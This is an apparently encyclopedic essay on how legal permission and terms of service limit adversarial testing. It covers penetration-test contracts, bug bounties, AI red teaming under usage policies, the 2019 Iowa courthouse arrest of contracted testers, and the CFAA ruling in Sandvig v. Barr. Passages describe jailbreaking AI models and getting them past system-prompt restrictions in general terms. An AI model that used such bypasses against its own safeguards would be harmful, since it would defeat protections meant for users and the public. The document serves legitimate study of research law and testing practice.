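# Legal authorization and terms of service as limits on independent adversarial testing

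## How permission works in adversarial testing

Adversarial testing means looking for a system's weaknesses by attacking it as an enemy would. Its best-known form is the penetration test, an agreed attempt to break into a computer system or a building. Red teaming is the wider term for testing by imitating an adversary. Red teaming an AI model means trying to draw out behavior that the developer wants to prevent, often with a jailbreak, an input that makes the model produce what its safeguards should block.

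Adversarial testing needs permission because an observer can't tell it from an attack. Picking a lock, guessing a password or prompting a model for bomb-making instructions looks the same whether the person means to report the flaw or use it. Azure China, the Chinese branch of Microsoft's cloud-computing service, asks customers to get approval at least seven days ahead because testing "can be indistinguishable from a real attack". Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008) warn in *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, written for US federal agencies, that a real intruder may strike during a test. They want testers to list their machines' network addresses so that administrators can tell the two apart. Because motive is hard to see, much of the law and most contracts depend on whether whoever controls the target agreed beforehand, which is easier to check.

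Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that a red team in computer security is a group with authority to imitate an attack, while AI researchers also use the term for outsiders who test a released model with or without the company's explicit consent.

### The papers of a contracted test

A hired tester works under several documents, and the client and tester usually sign the more general ones first. The first is often a mutual non-disclosure agreement, which lets the client talk frankly about its systems while the two sides decide what to test.

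The master agreement sets the general terms of the relationship but does not itself commission any test. The security newsletter tl;dr sec describes it as the document that lawyers mark up and negotiate, and that every later order refers back to. Liability terms often belong in this agreement. Scarfone and colleagues suggest that lawyers on both sides add clauses on who pays for damage, especially for intrusive tests.

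The service order, which many firms call a statement of work, covers a specific job. The *Standard Terms and Conditions* (2025) of Coalfire Federal, a US testing firm, require a document signed by both parties that states the services, price, schedule and place of work. The nonprofit Center for Internet Security (CIS) requires a separate written agreement for any additional assessment. These requirements protect the tester as much as the client, because clients often ask for extra work partway through a job. PTES's *Pre-engagement Interactions*, part of a standard written by working penetration testers, warns that after an undocumented request it can be hard to establish who said what.

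The rules of engagement fix the scope and conduct of the test. Scope, in the broad sense, means the targets, methods, people and times that a permission covers. PTES uses the word only for what the testers will attack, and covers how they will do it in the rules of engagement. The template by Scarfone and colleagues has room for every tester's name, their hours, permitted locations and tools, the systems they may attack, an "exclude list" of systems they may not touch, and when to halt. The part on permitted acts has the legal effect. An organization's own policies normally forbid anyone to attack its systems, and this part lifts that ban for these testers during this job. Testers who want to depart from the rules of engagement need specific permission, normally in writing, from the person who signed them.

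Testers carry a short letter of authorization. For physical tests, Scarfone and colleagues recommend a form with signatures and contact details that the team can show to police or guards. Wood (2019), in *6 Best Practices for Performing Physical Penetration Tests*, writes that consultants at his firm, Bishop Fox, carry what amounts to a "get out of jail free" card. The letter offers less protection than that nickname suggests, because it is only evidence of consent, and the consent is valid only as far as the signer has authority over the premises being tested.

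Someone also has to be available if the police call during the night. PTES therefore recommends an emergency contact list with two technical contacts at the client, two at each target organization (which may be separate from the client) and one senior manager. Each entry records whether that person may discuss the test and gives two ways to reach them at any hour. Wood would also tell the local police about the test in advance, where the job allows it.

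Extensive paperwork does not settle every question about permission. Two testers were arrested in 2019 during a job at an Iowa courthouse for which Security Boulevard (2020) listed a master agreement, a service order, rules of engagement, a sheet of requirements and assumptions, and a separate authorization for social engineering (deceiving people to get in).

### Hired, invited and uninvited testers

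A contracted tester can negotiate the scope of the test before signing. If the rules of engagement leave out the most interesting server, the tester can ask the client to add it.

In a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for flaws found within a stated scope, the owner publishes a standing permission instead of negotiating with each tester. Anyone who keeps to its terms may test. Microsoft applies the same rules to customers testing their own resources, the consultants they hire and bounty researchers. The rules encourage attempts to get an AI system past the restrictions in its system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model). They forbid extracting training data or model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. They also forbid any further use of a flaw once a researcher has demonstrated it. Some organizations publish only a vulnerability disclosure policy,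 which sets rules for outsiders who look for and report flaws but need not offer a reward.

An independent tester is someone whom the owner has not hired or selected and does not supervise. In the AI cases, this person typically has only an ordinary account, which gives access to the model but not permission to attack it. The terms of service, the contract a user accepts to use an online service, then govern what the tester may do. An AI provider's terms include a usage policy, which lists forbidden uses and outputs. Longpre and colleagues explain that breaching the usage policy breaches the terms, and that the company can respond by closing the account or going to court. This is awkward for red teamers because the forbidden outputs are what they need to test for.

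Independent testers have the weakest permission but the most freedom to choose what to test. Longpre and colleagues argue that evaluators chosen by a company have a conflict of interest, and they credit outsiders with finding flaws such as ways around safeguards through languages with little training data. They also acknowledge that the same terms of service exist to deter people who want the forbidden output for its own sake, and that a provider cannot easily tell from a prompt whether such a person or a researcher wrote it.

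### What can follow from testing without permission

Prosecution is the most serious consequence, and the target's owner does not control whether it happens. Testing a building might lead to a burglary charge, and testing a computer in the United States might lead to a charge under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal computer-crime law. A company can promise not to sue, but Longpre and colleagues point out that such a promise covers only civil liability, not criminal liability.

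The owner can also sue under a statute, even if the two sides never had a contract. The CFAA allows civil suits against people who access a computer without authorization or exceed their authorization, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US copyright law, allows civil suits against people who get around technical locks on copyrighted works.

A suit for breach of contract requires an agreement. It can be brought against an account holder who accepted the terms of service or a hired firm that tested outside its rules of engagement. The court considers what the parties agreed to and what losses the breach caused, so a tester can lose without having committed a crime.

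A company can suspend a researcher's account without involving a prosecutor or a judge, and the terms that Longpre and colleagues reviewed let companies do so without giving reasons or hearing an appeal. They knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, but withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity. When a model is reachable only through an account, suspension ends the study and any other work that depended on the same login. A promise not to sue doesn't prevent suspension, so their 2024 proposal pairs a legal safe harbor against lawsuits with a technical one against suspensions.

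One act can lead to several penalties at once. According to AWS's *Load and penetration / security testing policies for Connect Customer*, customers of Amazon's hosted call-center service who run a heavy-traffic test without approval risk suspension and may also face prosecution.

### Five questions to ask of any test

1. Who controls the target? Control is often split, between a landlord and a tenant or between the owner of an application and the owner of the server under it. After the Iowa arrests, KGLO's *New rules for cybersecurity tests after controversial courthouse break-ins* reported, county officials called the testers' letter invalid because the county owned the courthouse and the state did not.
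2. Did that party consent before the act? A published bounty counts as consent in advance. Thanks after the event may end a quarrel, but the tester took the risk without cover.
3. Which acts, people and times does the consent cover? Consent to a scan is not consent to crack passwords. Scarfone and colleagues want the plan to state even how the testers will obtain the passwords they crack.
4. Which other parties or laws does it not bind? A client cannot waive the rights of its suppliers or the criminal law. PTES leaves it to each tester to check the law of every country where a target server stands, since the tester "will have to answer for any transgressions".
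5. What happens if it is disputed? Somebody has to decide whether an act was in scope, and it matters a great deal whether that is a court, a named contact or the company's own staff.

### A worked example: testing on another company's servers

In a hypothetical case, a chain of clinics hires a firm to test its online booking application. The application runs on virtual machines (rented computers that exist as software) in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Patients who forget their password call an automated phone line, which the clinics run on Amazon's Connect Customer. The clinics' head of IT signs rules of engagement for four named testers to test the application and the phone line at night over two weeks.

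Three companies may control parts of a target when only one has signed a permission to test it. Scarfone and colleagues note that when part of a network sits with a third party, the owner of that part usually has to consent in writing too. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard likewise states that clients "do not speak for their third party providers".

The booking application runs on Azure. Since June 2017, Microsoft has not required approval for tests of a customer's own Azure resources, as long as any outside firm has the customer's written authorization. Microsoft does not supply that authorization, so the testers need the clinics' signature as well as the permission in Microsoft's published rules. If the clinics had rented from Azure China, they would have had to apply for approval first.

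The head of IT authorized testing of the phone line, but the clinics had no right to give that permission. The line runs on Connect Customer, a service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. AWS likewise lets customers test resources in their own accounts without approval, but it bars tests of the underlying AWS services. It supports no customer penetration tests of Connect Customer at all, citing the risk of damage. A careful firm therefore removes the phone line from the job before starting.

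On the third night, the testers find that the application's upload form lets them run their own code on the clinics' virtual machine. While exploring the machine, one of them notices what looks like a weakness in Azure itself, perhaps a path to another customer's data. Microsoft's rules require her to stop and report it. Azure's automated abuse detection may also flag the testers' traffic, and Microsoft reserves the right to interrupt even a valid test. The firm would then send Microsoft its authorization and a description of the work and wait for a reply.

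The final report describes the upload flaw, and the clinics fix it. But the report leaves out several things an intruder would have tried. The testers never tried patients' passwords that had leaked from other websites, because Microsoft's rules prohibit using anyone else's credentials, even public ones. They didn't find out whether a caller could trick the phone line into resetting a stranger's password. They also didn't determine how far the Azure weakness exposes the clinics, which is now a matter for Microsoft.

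These limits are reasonable, because other customers' data sits on the same hardware and a clumsy test could take down a service that thousands of businesses rely on. Amazon also tests Connect Customer itself, though presumably not the phone menu the clinics built on it. The danger is that a manager who sees no findings about the phone line may assume it is secure when nobody checked it. Testing firms guard against this in their contracts. For example, the standard terms of Coalfire Federal (2023) limit the outcome of any security assessment to an examination at one point in time, within the scope of the service order. PTES advises testers to tell clients plainly that a test of a hosted web application will not uncover flaws in the infrastructure beneath it.

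Permission affects what a test can find even within the agreed scope. Scarfone and colleagues observe that testers, unlike attackers, often have to keep to set hours. They add that administrators who know a test is coming sometimes tighten their settings for the test and restore the old ones afterwards. Unannounced tests avoid that problem, but they leave more people on site who don't know that the intrusion is authorized.

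## The arrest of two contracted testers at an Iowa courthouse

Shortly after midnight on September 11, 2019, police responding to a burglar alarm found Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn inside the Dallas County Courthouse in Adel, Iowa. The two men were penetration testers from Coalfire, a Colorado security firm. The state court system had hired Coalfire to find ways into its buildings and records, and a state official confirmed this by telephone within minutes. The county sheriff had the men jailed anyway. The county attorney dropped the case some months later, and in January 2026 the county agreed to pay them $600,000.

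People on both sides tended to mix up two arguments, one over whether the testers had kept to the hours and methods in their contract, and the other over whether the state courts could let anyone break into a county-owned building. Better drafting could have settled only the first, because the contract was between Coalfire and the courts, and the county was not a party to it.

### What the state courts ordered

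The Iowa Judicial Branch, the state's court system, had hired Coalfire before. In 2015 its administrators signed a master agreement, a service order and rules of engagement with the firm, which reported its findings that May. Later accounts of that job differ. *Plaintiffs' Statement of Facts in Resistance to Motion for Summary Judgment*, filed in DeMercurio and Wynn's lawsuit against the county, lists physical penetration among the activities the courts ordered in 2015. According to the Iowa Legislative Services Agency's *Senate Committee on Government Oversight Meeting* (2019), a summary by the legislature's nonpartisan staff, court officials told state senators that the 2015 testers worked in business hours, kept to areas the courts controlled and did not break in. The officials also said that Coalfire was told in 2015 that the courts do not control county courthouses, but may not have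 been told again in 2019.

Coalfire drafted the 2019 papers from the 2015 set, and no lawyer for the courts reviewed them. The papers named five places: the Judicial Branch Building, the Polk County Courthouse, a juvenile justice center and a criminal court area, all in Des Moines, and the Dallas County Courthouse in Adel. The testers were to try to physically enter three of the five, including the one in Adel, between September 8 and September 13. According to Security Today's *Men Arrested For Breaking Into Iowa Courthouse Were Hired to Conduct Security* (2019), the contract let them follow employees through doors, search the trash and pick locks. They were not to do significant damage, such as breaking windows. The contract put some areas of the Judicial Branch Building off limits, but no areas of the county courthouses.

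One section of the rules of engagement set testing hours as 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. Mountain time, although Iowa is on Central time. Another allowed physical testing "during the day and evening".

Coalfire also asked whether to warn local police, and Mark Headlee, the courts' director of information technology, marked "no". A warning would have made it impossible to test how the police respond. The county therefore learned of the test when its courthouse alarm went off.

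Headlee signed the testers' letter of authorization together with John Hoover, an information technology manager, and Andrew Shirley, who handled security for the courts. All three worked for the state, and nobody from Dallas County or Polk County signed.

In the first days, the testers got into the Judicial Branch Building and left a business card on an employee's desk. McAndrew (2019), in *Coalfire CEO Tom McAndrew statement*, quotes the next morning's emailed reply, "I guess I owe you a congratulations." The lawsuit papers identify Hoover as the sender.

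### The night of September 10–11, 2019

The testers' filing is the fullest account of the night. Their lawyer chose the extracts in it, but most of the timestamps come from police body cameras.

The two men reached the courthouse at about midnight and found a door unlocked. They closed and locked it to test the building in the state its owners meant to leave it, then opened the door with a cut card, a piece of plastic that slips a latch. Once inside, they set off the alarm on purpose, according to both men and Coalfire's chief executive, McAndrew, and waited to see who would come.

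- **12:31 a.m.** Terry Wright, an officer of the Adel city police, arrived at the north doors. County deputies followed.
- **12:41.** The testers came down the stairs on the south side with their hands raised. They handed over their driver's licenses and the letter.
- **12:45.** Wynn offered to show the deputies the rules of engagement and service order, which were on a laptop in his backpack. Nobody took him up on it.
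- **12:47.** Five deputies and Wright were now on the scene. One of the deputies, Sergeant Vanderleest, walked off with the letter and telephoned Shirley, who said he thought it covered the situation.
- **12:53.** Vanderleest told his colleagues that the courts had confirmed the contract. A deputy asked whether the two were "good to go", and he said yes.
- **12:54.** The deputy told the testers they could leave. They stayed to talk about their work.
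- **12:56.** Sheriff Chad Leonard arrived, and one deputy switched off his body camera.
- **12:57.** Leonard told the testers that the courthouse was the county's property and not the court's. DeMercurio answered, "This is the address they gave us."
- **12:58.** Leonard asked Wright to take the two men in. Wright did not want to, and Leonard told his deputies that they were going to jail.
- **1:04.** Deputies arrested the testers for burglary and walked them over to the county jail.

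Leonard had not spoken to any state official before he gave the order. He talked to Shirley twice afterwards, at 1:46 and 3:38 a.m. Shirley insisted that the testers were doing their job and pointed out that the courts had offices in the building. In a sworn pretrial deposition, Leonard said he had felt "offended" and compared himself to a homeowner after a break-in.

County officials gave a different account at the Senate hearing. They said that the sheriff's office was responsible for securing the courthouse, that several county offices with no link to the courts worked there, and that nobody had told them of any test. Leonard later gave another reason for the arrest. Shirley would not come out to the jail, he said, so he had not believed Shirley was a state employee. Shirley denied that anyone had asked him to come. The recorded remarks favor the testers on this point, since Leonard objected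 on camera to the state's authority over the building and voiced no doubt about who the men were. Vanderleest also defended the sheriff, calling him professional and calm, and testified that he himself had planned to investigate further. But he conceded that the testers would have left if Leonard had not arrived.

### From a burglary charge to a settlement

The testers were first accused of third-degree burglary and possession of burglary tools. The Associated Press (2019) reported that burglary alone carried up to five years in prison. Jail staff first held the testers on bonds of $5,000. At a hearing at about nine that morning, Magistrate Andrea Flanagan raised the bonds to $50,000 each.

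Flanagan later swore that she had not known that the courts had hired the men, and that she would have considered releasing them without bail if she had. Between seven and eight that morning, before the hearing, a court administrator whom Sheriff Leonard trusted had told him that the officials named in the letter did work for the state. Leonard said under oath that he and the county attorney, Chuck Sinnard, had advised the magistrate that the testers might be telling the truth. Sinnard testified that he went to the hearing alone, asked for bond and did not tell the court this. Coalfire posted the $100,000, and the testers left jail after about 20 hours by their count.

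On October 29 Sinnard reduced the charges to trespass. Burglary generally requires intent to commit another crime inside, which was hard to allege against people who had waited for the police. Trespass depends much more on permission, so the lesser charge was closer to the sheriff's objection. Leonard had argued for his position before the reduction, and he joined a later call with Sinnard, McAndrew and the testers' defense lawyer. Security Today (2020) reported on February 4, 2020 that the county had dropped all charges.

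DeMercurio and Wynn then sued the county and Leonard. Their lawyer, Diaz (2026), reports in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* that the two agreed on January 21, 2026, to dismiss the case for $600,000, with no confidentiality requirement. The county admitted no liability, according to *A Chilling Precedent for Cybersecurity Professionals* on the security blog Breached.company.

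The payment left open whether the testers' work was authorized. A county may pay to avoid a trial for many reasons, and neither the criminal case nor the lawsuit reached a verdict. Dallas County had argued in the lawsuit that the State Court Administrator had no authority to let anyone into a county-owned courthouse, and no jury decided whether that was correct. *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (De Mercurio and Wynn, 2026) therefore goes too far in saying that the payment "confirms" their work was authorized.

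The state courts, which had signed the letter, paid no part of the settlement. Diaz says this was because the legislature had granted them immunity. He describes the affair as a "turf war" between the sheriff and the Judicial Branch, with the testers caught in it.

### The dispute over hours and methods

The courts consented to the test beforehand in writing, so consent is the easiest of the five questions set out earlier to answer here. It is less clear what they consented to, partly because their account changed. In September 2019 the court administration said that it had hired Coalfire to test electronic access to records and not "forced entry into a building" (Associated Press, 2019). But the contract that the state released named targets for a physical penetration test, a mismatch that Hanson (2019) pointed out at the time in *Courthouse break-ins appear part of Iowa security contract*.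 In a statement reproduced in Security Boulevard's *The Beans Shall We Say Have Been Spilt* (2019), the administration attributed the trouble to different interpretations of the scope and apologized to both counties.

The testers have the better case on methods. Leonard said they had forced a door, which he thought the letter did not allow. In his deposition, he said that by force he meant lockpicks and the plastic card, and that he knew of no damage. The contract plainly permitted lockpicking. Court officials told senators they had expected Coalfire to use the picks on rooms where the courts kept data, but nobody had written that limit into the documents.

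Leonard also accused the testers of trying to turn off the alarm. He could not point to any evidence he had for this at the time, and DeMercurio denied it under oath. The testers disputed that they had disabled alarms or broken doors open, and never claimed a right to do either in their filing. The most awkward fact for Coalfire is that the Polk County sheriff reported physical damage after looking into the entry in Des Moines.

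The permitted hours are less clear. Court officials told the Senate that testing outside 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. needed their approval and that they knew of no request for it. The testers relied on the clause about "day and evening". In their filing, they took "evening" to mean 6 p.m. to 6 a.m., which stretches the word's ordinary meaning considerably. In 2026 they went further and wrote that the courts had specifically asked them to concentrate on covert entry after hours.

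The signatories' actions at the time are better evidence than anyone's later statements. On September 10, Hoover congratulated the testers for getting into the Judicial Branch Building, an entry the courts later described as after-hours. In the early hours of September 11, Shirley told a sergeant that the letter covered a courthouse break-in that had just happened, and then argued with the sheriff about it. So two of the three men who signed the letter seem to have accepted night work before it became a scandal. Their superiors may well have been surprised, but a tester can only go by what the client's named contacts tell him, and DeMercurio and Wynn had little reason to think these contacts objected to the hour.

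### A client who controls only part of the target

Leonard's objection would have applied even if the contract had explicitly allowed picking locks at midnight. Reason's *Brickbat* (2026) reports his position that he controlled the courthouse and only he could authorize such work.

The county had the stronger ownership claim, though not quite in the way Leonard described. The Iowa Legislature's *331.502 General duties*, a section of the state code, gives the county auditor "general custody and control of the courthouse", subject to the direction of the county board, and does not mention the sheriff. Under that text, a letter signed by Leonard alone might also have been defective, although it would have spared the testers the arrest.

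However, the courts also occupied part of the building and helped set its security rules. Iowa counties must provide the district court with space, and Leonard agreed in his deposition that the Judicial Branch was a "rent-free tenant". The building held courtrooms, the clerk's office and juvenile court staff, and everyone shared a conference room. A judge chaired the courthouse security committee. In 2008 another judge signed a courthouse security order that bound everyone who entered, including county employees, and made the sheriff responsible for carrying it out. In 2017 the Iowa Supreme Court banned weapons from courthouses statewide, even in public areas, and based the ban on its constitutional power to supervise the lower courts.

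These orders show that the courts had a say in security outside the courtrooms, but not that they could let a stranger through a locked outer door at night. When the courts ban guns in the hallway, the sheriff knows about the rule and can enforce it to keep people safe. Coalfire's test, by contrast, sent people past his locks without his knowledge. It also exposed county offices whose records had nothing to do with the courts. The county therefore seems to have had the stronger claim over the front door, though the answer could easily be different for the courts' own rooms.

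That distinction doesn't help a tester much, because a tester has to pass through the county's door and corridors to reach the courts' rooms, as would a thief who wanted court records. The courts therefore had an interest in whether the front door was secure, since the safety of their files depended on a lock the county maintained. But that interest didn't give them the authority to let someone pick the lock. The clinics in the earlier example were in the same position with the cloud services they rented.

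The testers could have had good reason to believe the state had the authority even if it did not. DeMercurio and Wynn had a list of addresses from a branch of state government and a letter from three of its officials. Coalfire is easier to criticize, if court officials were right that they had told the firm in 2015 who controlled the courthouses. The client had even less excuse, because it had known this all along.

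The obvious remedy was for the county to sign the authorization too. Dallas County already had a committee where judges, court staff and county officials discussed the building's security. The Iowa State Association of Counties' *Guidelines for Court Public Bldg Security* (2016) preserves guidelines that the courts and counties drew up jointly in 2015. These recommended having an expert evaluate court buildings and told counties to add the findings to their security plans. They also called for good locks and intrusion alarms on outer doors. So the county had been encouraged to get roughly the kind of advice that Coalfire was selling, and the courts and county could have used the committee to arrange it.

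The county board could have signed the authorization, and one senior officer could have known the dates, without the deputies on shift or the dispatcher being told. This would address the main argument against asking the county, which is that the client learns little from the response of a sheriff's office that knows a break-in is coming. However, each extra person who knows might reveal the test, and a county that dislikes the idea can refuse, in which case the courts learn nothing about the front door. A more modest test would start inside. A court employee would let the testers into the hallway, and they would attack only the doors of the courts' own rooms. The 2015 job, as officials described it, was closer to this.

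Agreement beforehand would also have dealt with the last of the five questions, who decides when someone disputes the permission. At one in the morning the decision fell to Leonard, who believed he was the injured party and also had the power to arrest. Vanderleest had read the same letter and called the same client, but his decision stood for only about three minutes. McAndrew wrote that Coalfire had done hundreds of such jobs, and that until then a letter and a call from the client had always been enough to get its people released. Testers had apparently been relying on police to accept a letter without anyone asking whether the signer had authority over the building. Compiling the emergency contact list described earlier would have exposed this gap in advance, because someone would have had to call the county for the names.

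### The review, the senators and the chief justice's order

The Iowa Supreme Court hired a law firm, Faegre Baker Daniels, to find out what had gone wrong. The Iowa Judicial Branch's *Iowa Supreme Court Hires Law Firm for Independent Investigation* names two attorneys as leaders of the investigation and the chief justice's counsel as the liaison. The firm was therefore working for one side of the dispute. It also received no information from law enforcement or the Dallas County attorney's office. Its findings are still easier to believe because they were unflattering to the court that hired it.

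The law firm that investigated reported in October 2019 that the contract language was ambiguous and that court officials had managed and supervised the testing program poorly. KGLO quoted the firm as describing "disagreements and confusion" about what the parties had signed. The firm found no deception or ill intent by the court administrators or by Coalfire. In its view, the greatest failure was that nobody had considered what the test might mean for the counties, which provide security for their courthouses. Leonard had settled the question of the courts' authority in under two minutes, but the firm was still unsure after several weeks with the contracts. It found that the courts appeared to have power over security in the areas they oversee inside a county courthouse, but it could not say whether this extended beyond the courtrooms, jury rooms and judges' chambers.

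At a Senate hearing on October 4, Amy Sinclair, who chaired the oversight committee, said the courts had no business authorizing break-ins at buildings they neither owned nor guarded. *Iowa chief justice apologizes for courthouse break-ins* (Hanson, 2019) reported that senators also faulted administrators for signing contracts without checking them for errors. Senator Tony Bisignano called the job a "covert stupid operation" that had put both the police and the testers in danger.

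The danger deserves to be taken seriously. The Polk County sheriff said that deputies answering an alarm go inside assuming a crime may be under way. A State Patrol lieutenant said his officers would have responded similarly at the Judicial Branch Building. Zach Whiting, another senator, worried that county staff working late might run into an intruder. Leonard told a security conference that five of his deputies had driven to the courthouse at 140 miles an hour, though the plaintiffs found no dashboard video of anyone going faster than 100. In Coalfire's defense, McAndrew pointed out that no officer drew a weapon and that his testers knew how to calm such encounters. Coming downstairs with their hands up surely helped, but one peaceful night is weak evidence of how often such a meeting would go wrong, and the deputies had not agreed to take the risk. A commander who knew about the test could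 have stepped in if the response had turned dangerous.

Chief Justice Mark Cady apologized at the hearing and accepted full responsibility. On October 10 he ordered changes, which the court administration adopted as policy. A lawyer had to review every information security contract, and the court administrator had to approve sensitive ones personally. Administrators had to consult sheriffs and building security about any penetration test. According to Raccoon Valley Radio, every contract also had to state precisely what testers could and couldn't do. The order also banned testers from breaking into courthouses or entering them outside business hours.

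Most of these measures would have prevented the arrest while still letting the courts learn about their buildings. A lawyer would probably have noticed that the contract had two clauses on hours. A call to the sheriff would have revealed the dispute over ownership before the test began. But the ban on physical break-ins and night entry ended the testing itself as well as the confusion about it. Even a county that wanted its courthouse tested at midnight, and was ready to sign for it, could not have had that done through the courts' program.

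Cady had reasons to impose an outright ban. His staff had just shown that they could not supervise this kind of work, legislators were angry, and the courts depend on county sheriffs every day. A ban is also much easier to follow than a procedure for joint consent. It was sensible as a temporary measure, but as a lasting rule it meant that the courts gave up a whole type of test because one had been arranged badly.

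### The 2020 bill on control of courthouses

The legislature tried to settle the question of authority with a bill proposed by Sinclair's committee, which became Senate File 2394. LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2020) gives the wording as introduced, under which the courts' space in a county building would remain the county's sole property and under its "exclusive control". The county would provide security and control physical access in a way that "aids judicial operations". It would also take over supervision of any courthouse law library from the judges.

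One clause went well beyond the Coalfire affair, leaving the county board to decide whether the security of the courts' space was adequate and barring any court from hearing a dispute about that decision. Judges who thought their building was unsafe could not have tested it without the county's consent or sued over its security.

The bill's supporters said it would end the ambiguity. It would drop the word "general" from the auditor's "general custody and control" to make the point clearer (Iowa Senate Democrats, 2020, *Government Oversight Committee Week 9 2020*). Whiting, who managed the bill in the Senate, called the testing "stupid", "dangerous" and "irresponsible" (Boshart, 2020, *Iowa Senate acts on courthouse jurisdiction*). He had also complained about the "cavalier attitude" of the "bandits" who claimed to have a get-out-of-jail-free card (Hanson, 2020, *Senate bill responds to county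 courthouse break-ins*). By then the county had dropped its charges against the testers.

The Senate passed the bill by 45 votes to 1 on March 11, 2020. LegiScan's *IA SF2394* (2020) records that the House sent it to the Local Government Committee two days later, where it died. The state code still contains the word "general". De Mercurio and Wynn wrote in 2026 that Iowa had "enacted restrictions" on security testing after their arrest, which fits the chief justice's order but not this bill. The courts restricted their own testers, but the law on who can consent to a test of a shared courthouse remained as unclear as it was when the two were arrested.

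### What a daytime, announced test cannot find

Tests during business hours are still useful. Court officials described the kind they considered normal, in which a tester plugs a harmless imitation of a malicious device into a computer, sits at an open desk to see whether anyone objects, or follows an employee through a staff entrance. These methods show whether people challenge strangers, and a thief may well prefer them to a break-in.

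Other weaknesses exist only when the building is empty. During the day the public doors are open and people are moving about, so a tester can't learn whether the last person out locks up, whether the alarm detects someone on the upper floors, or what staff leave on their desks overnight. McAndrew listed open doors and passwords in plain view among his firm's typical findings.

Some of this can be checked piece by piece. A locksmith can see that a plastic card would open a latch, and an alarm company can schedule a test of its sensors. These inspections don't show how the pieces work together when nobody is expecting a test. Someone may habitually leave a door with an excellent lock open at night, or a dispatcher may assume an alarm is another false one even though it worked as designed.

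A test reveals even less if it is announced. Cady's order required administrators to consult the sheriff, though his deputies would not necessarily find out. But with entry limited to business hours and break-ins forbidden, a test could no longer show how long the police take to answer an alarm at night or what they do when they arrive.

The testers say that they got into every building on their list, often by trivial means, and that Iowa ignored the flaws they reported in order to calm a political controversy. They have an interest in saying so, since they now work together at a firm that sells such tests. The nighttime test in Adel did reveal at least two problems that a scheduled daytime visit would not have. The courthouse had been left unlocked, and the deputies who responded to the alarm had trouble getting in because their access cards did not work properly. A colleague had to come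 out and help them.

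## When breaking a website's terms is a crime

The Iowa dispute was about whose building the testers had entered, but a website usually has one undisputed owner, who sets the conditions of access in its terms of service. The legal question is whether a visitor who gets in by ordinary means and then breaks those terms has committed a computer crime comparable to burglary or only breached a contract. The answer matters a great deal to independent testers, who often have only an ordinary account.

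American courts have moved toward treating a breach of a website's terms as a contract matter rather than a crime, but they have not done so fully. People whom a company has personally told to stay out remain the most exposed.

### Two phrases in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main provision of the CFAA punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and thereby obtains information. Penalties range from a fine to ten years in prison. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the provision originally protected only certain financial information but now covers at least every computer that connects to the internet.

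Congress did not define "without authorization", but courts generally apply it to outside hackers, who have no right to use the computer at all. Congress did define "exceeds authorized access", as using authorized access to obtain or alter information "that the accesser is not entitled so to obtain or alter". This clause is aimed at inside hackers, who are allowed to use the computer but access information on it that is off limits to them.

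The definition leaves open what makes a person "entitled" to information. If a website's terms determine this, lying about one's age on a site that forbids false profile information is a federal crime, and the company can change what is criminal overnight by editing a web page. An AI provider could likewise make independent study of its safeguards a crime by banning attempts to get around them in its usage policy. The US government defended a similarly broad reading in both cases below.

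### Sandvig v. Barr: fake job seekers on hiring sites

Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists at Northeastern University, wanted to test whether the ranking algorithms on hiring websites discriminate by race, gender or age. They planned to create fictitious job seekers, post fictitious jobs and compare where the sites ranked each candidate. Their targets included LinkedIn, Monster, Glassdoor and Entelo. Every fake profile and job posting would state that it was not real, and the researchers would pay any fees. The plan still broke the sites' terms, which prohibited false information or fake accounts.

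In June 2016, before running the study, the two men sued the government together with two other researchers and a journalism nonprofit. They argued that the CFAA, as applied to their plan, violated their constitutional right to free speech. The government replied that the plaintiffs had no reason to expect prosecution. John Lynch, who headed the Justice Department's computer crime section, said he did not expect the department to bring such a case but testified that one was not "impossible".

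The evidence in the suit is mixed on how much the law was deterring research. Mislove testified that he worried about exposing his students to prosecution. There was also testimony that the researchers did not personally fear prosecution and had done similar work before. Wilson said that the new study had funding and ethics approval but no software, timetable or assigned students, and a study can stall at that stage for many reasons.

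In *Sandvig v. Barr*, decided on March 27, 2020, Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that the plan was not a crime under the CFAA. He therefore did not decide the free-speech question and dismissed the case as moot.

Bates began by dividing the internet into two zones, one open to everybody and one that requires permission. A person accesses a computer without authorization by getting past the barrier between them, so Bates had to decide what counts as a barrier. The government thought a notice on the home page was enough if it made entry conditional on a single term of service.

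Bates instead required an "authentication gate", a test he took from the law professor Orin Kerr's article *Norms of Computer Trespass*. A password is the standard example, because it checks whether the user is the person with the right to enter. Kerr argues that the owner must have made access depend on who the user is, and the user must have got in anyway. Merely getting around some piece of code is not enough. Wilson and Mislove would log in with usernames and passwords they had created themselves, on sites where anyone could do the same, so they would not bypass an authentication gate.

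Bates adopted the narrow reading for several reasons. Terms of service are long, dense and changeable, and few people read them, so they give poor notice of what is criminal. He also worried about private companies writing criminal law, which would turn "each website into its own criminal jurisdiction and each webmaster into his own legislature". Where the usual tools of interpretation leave real doubt about a criminal statute, courts must choose the narrower meaning. The narrow reading also let him avoid deciding whether the law violated the Constitution. For much the same reasons, he held that the researchers would not exceed authorized access either.

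The government's best argument was an analogy with private land. An owner can exclude people for almost any reason, and a company pays for its servers as a landowner pays for a field. Bates answered that the internet is open by default and that people constantly move between sites, often without noticing whose rules apply. That is a good argument against jailing someone over fine print, but a weaker one when a company has sent a particular person a letter telling them to leave. Bates expressly left that situation undecided, since no site had sent the researchers such a letter.

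He also left undecided whether a tester may use a real company's business details to pass a check, as Wilson had once done on CareerBuilder. He noted that breaking the terms might still bring civil liability under other laws. His ruling came from a trial court, so other judges need not follow it.

### Van Buren v. United States: gates up or down

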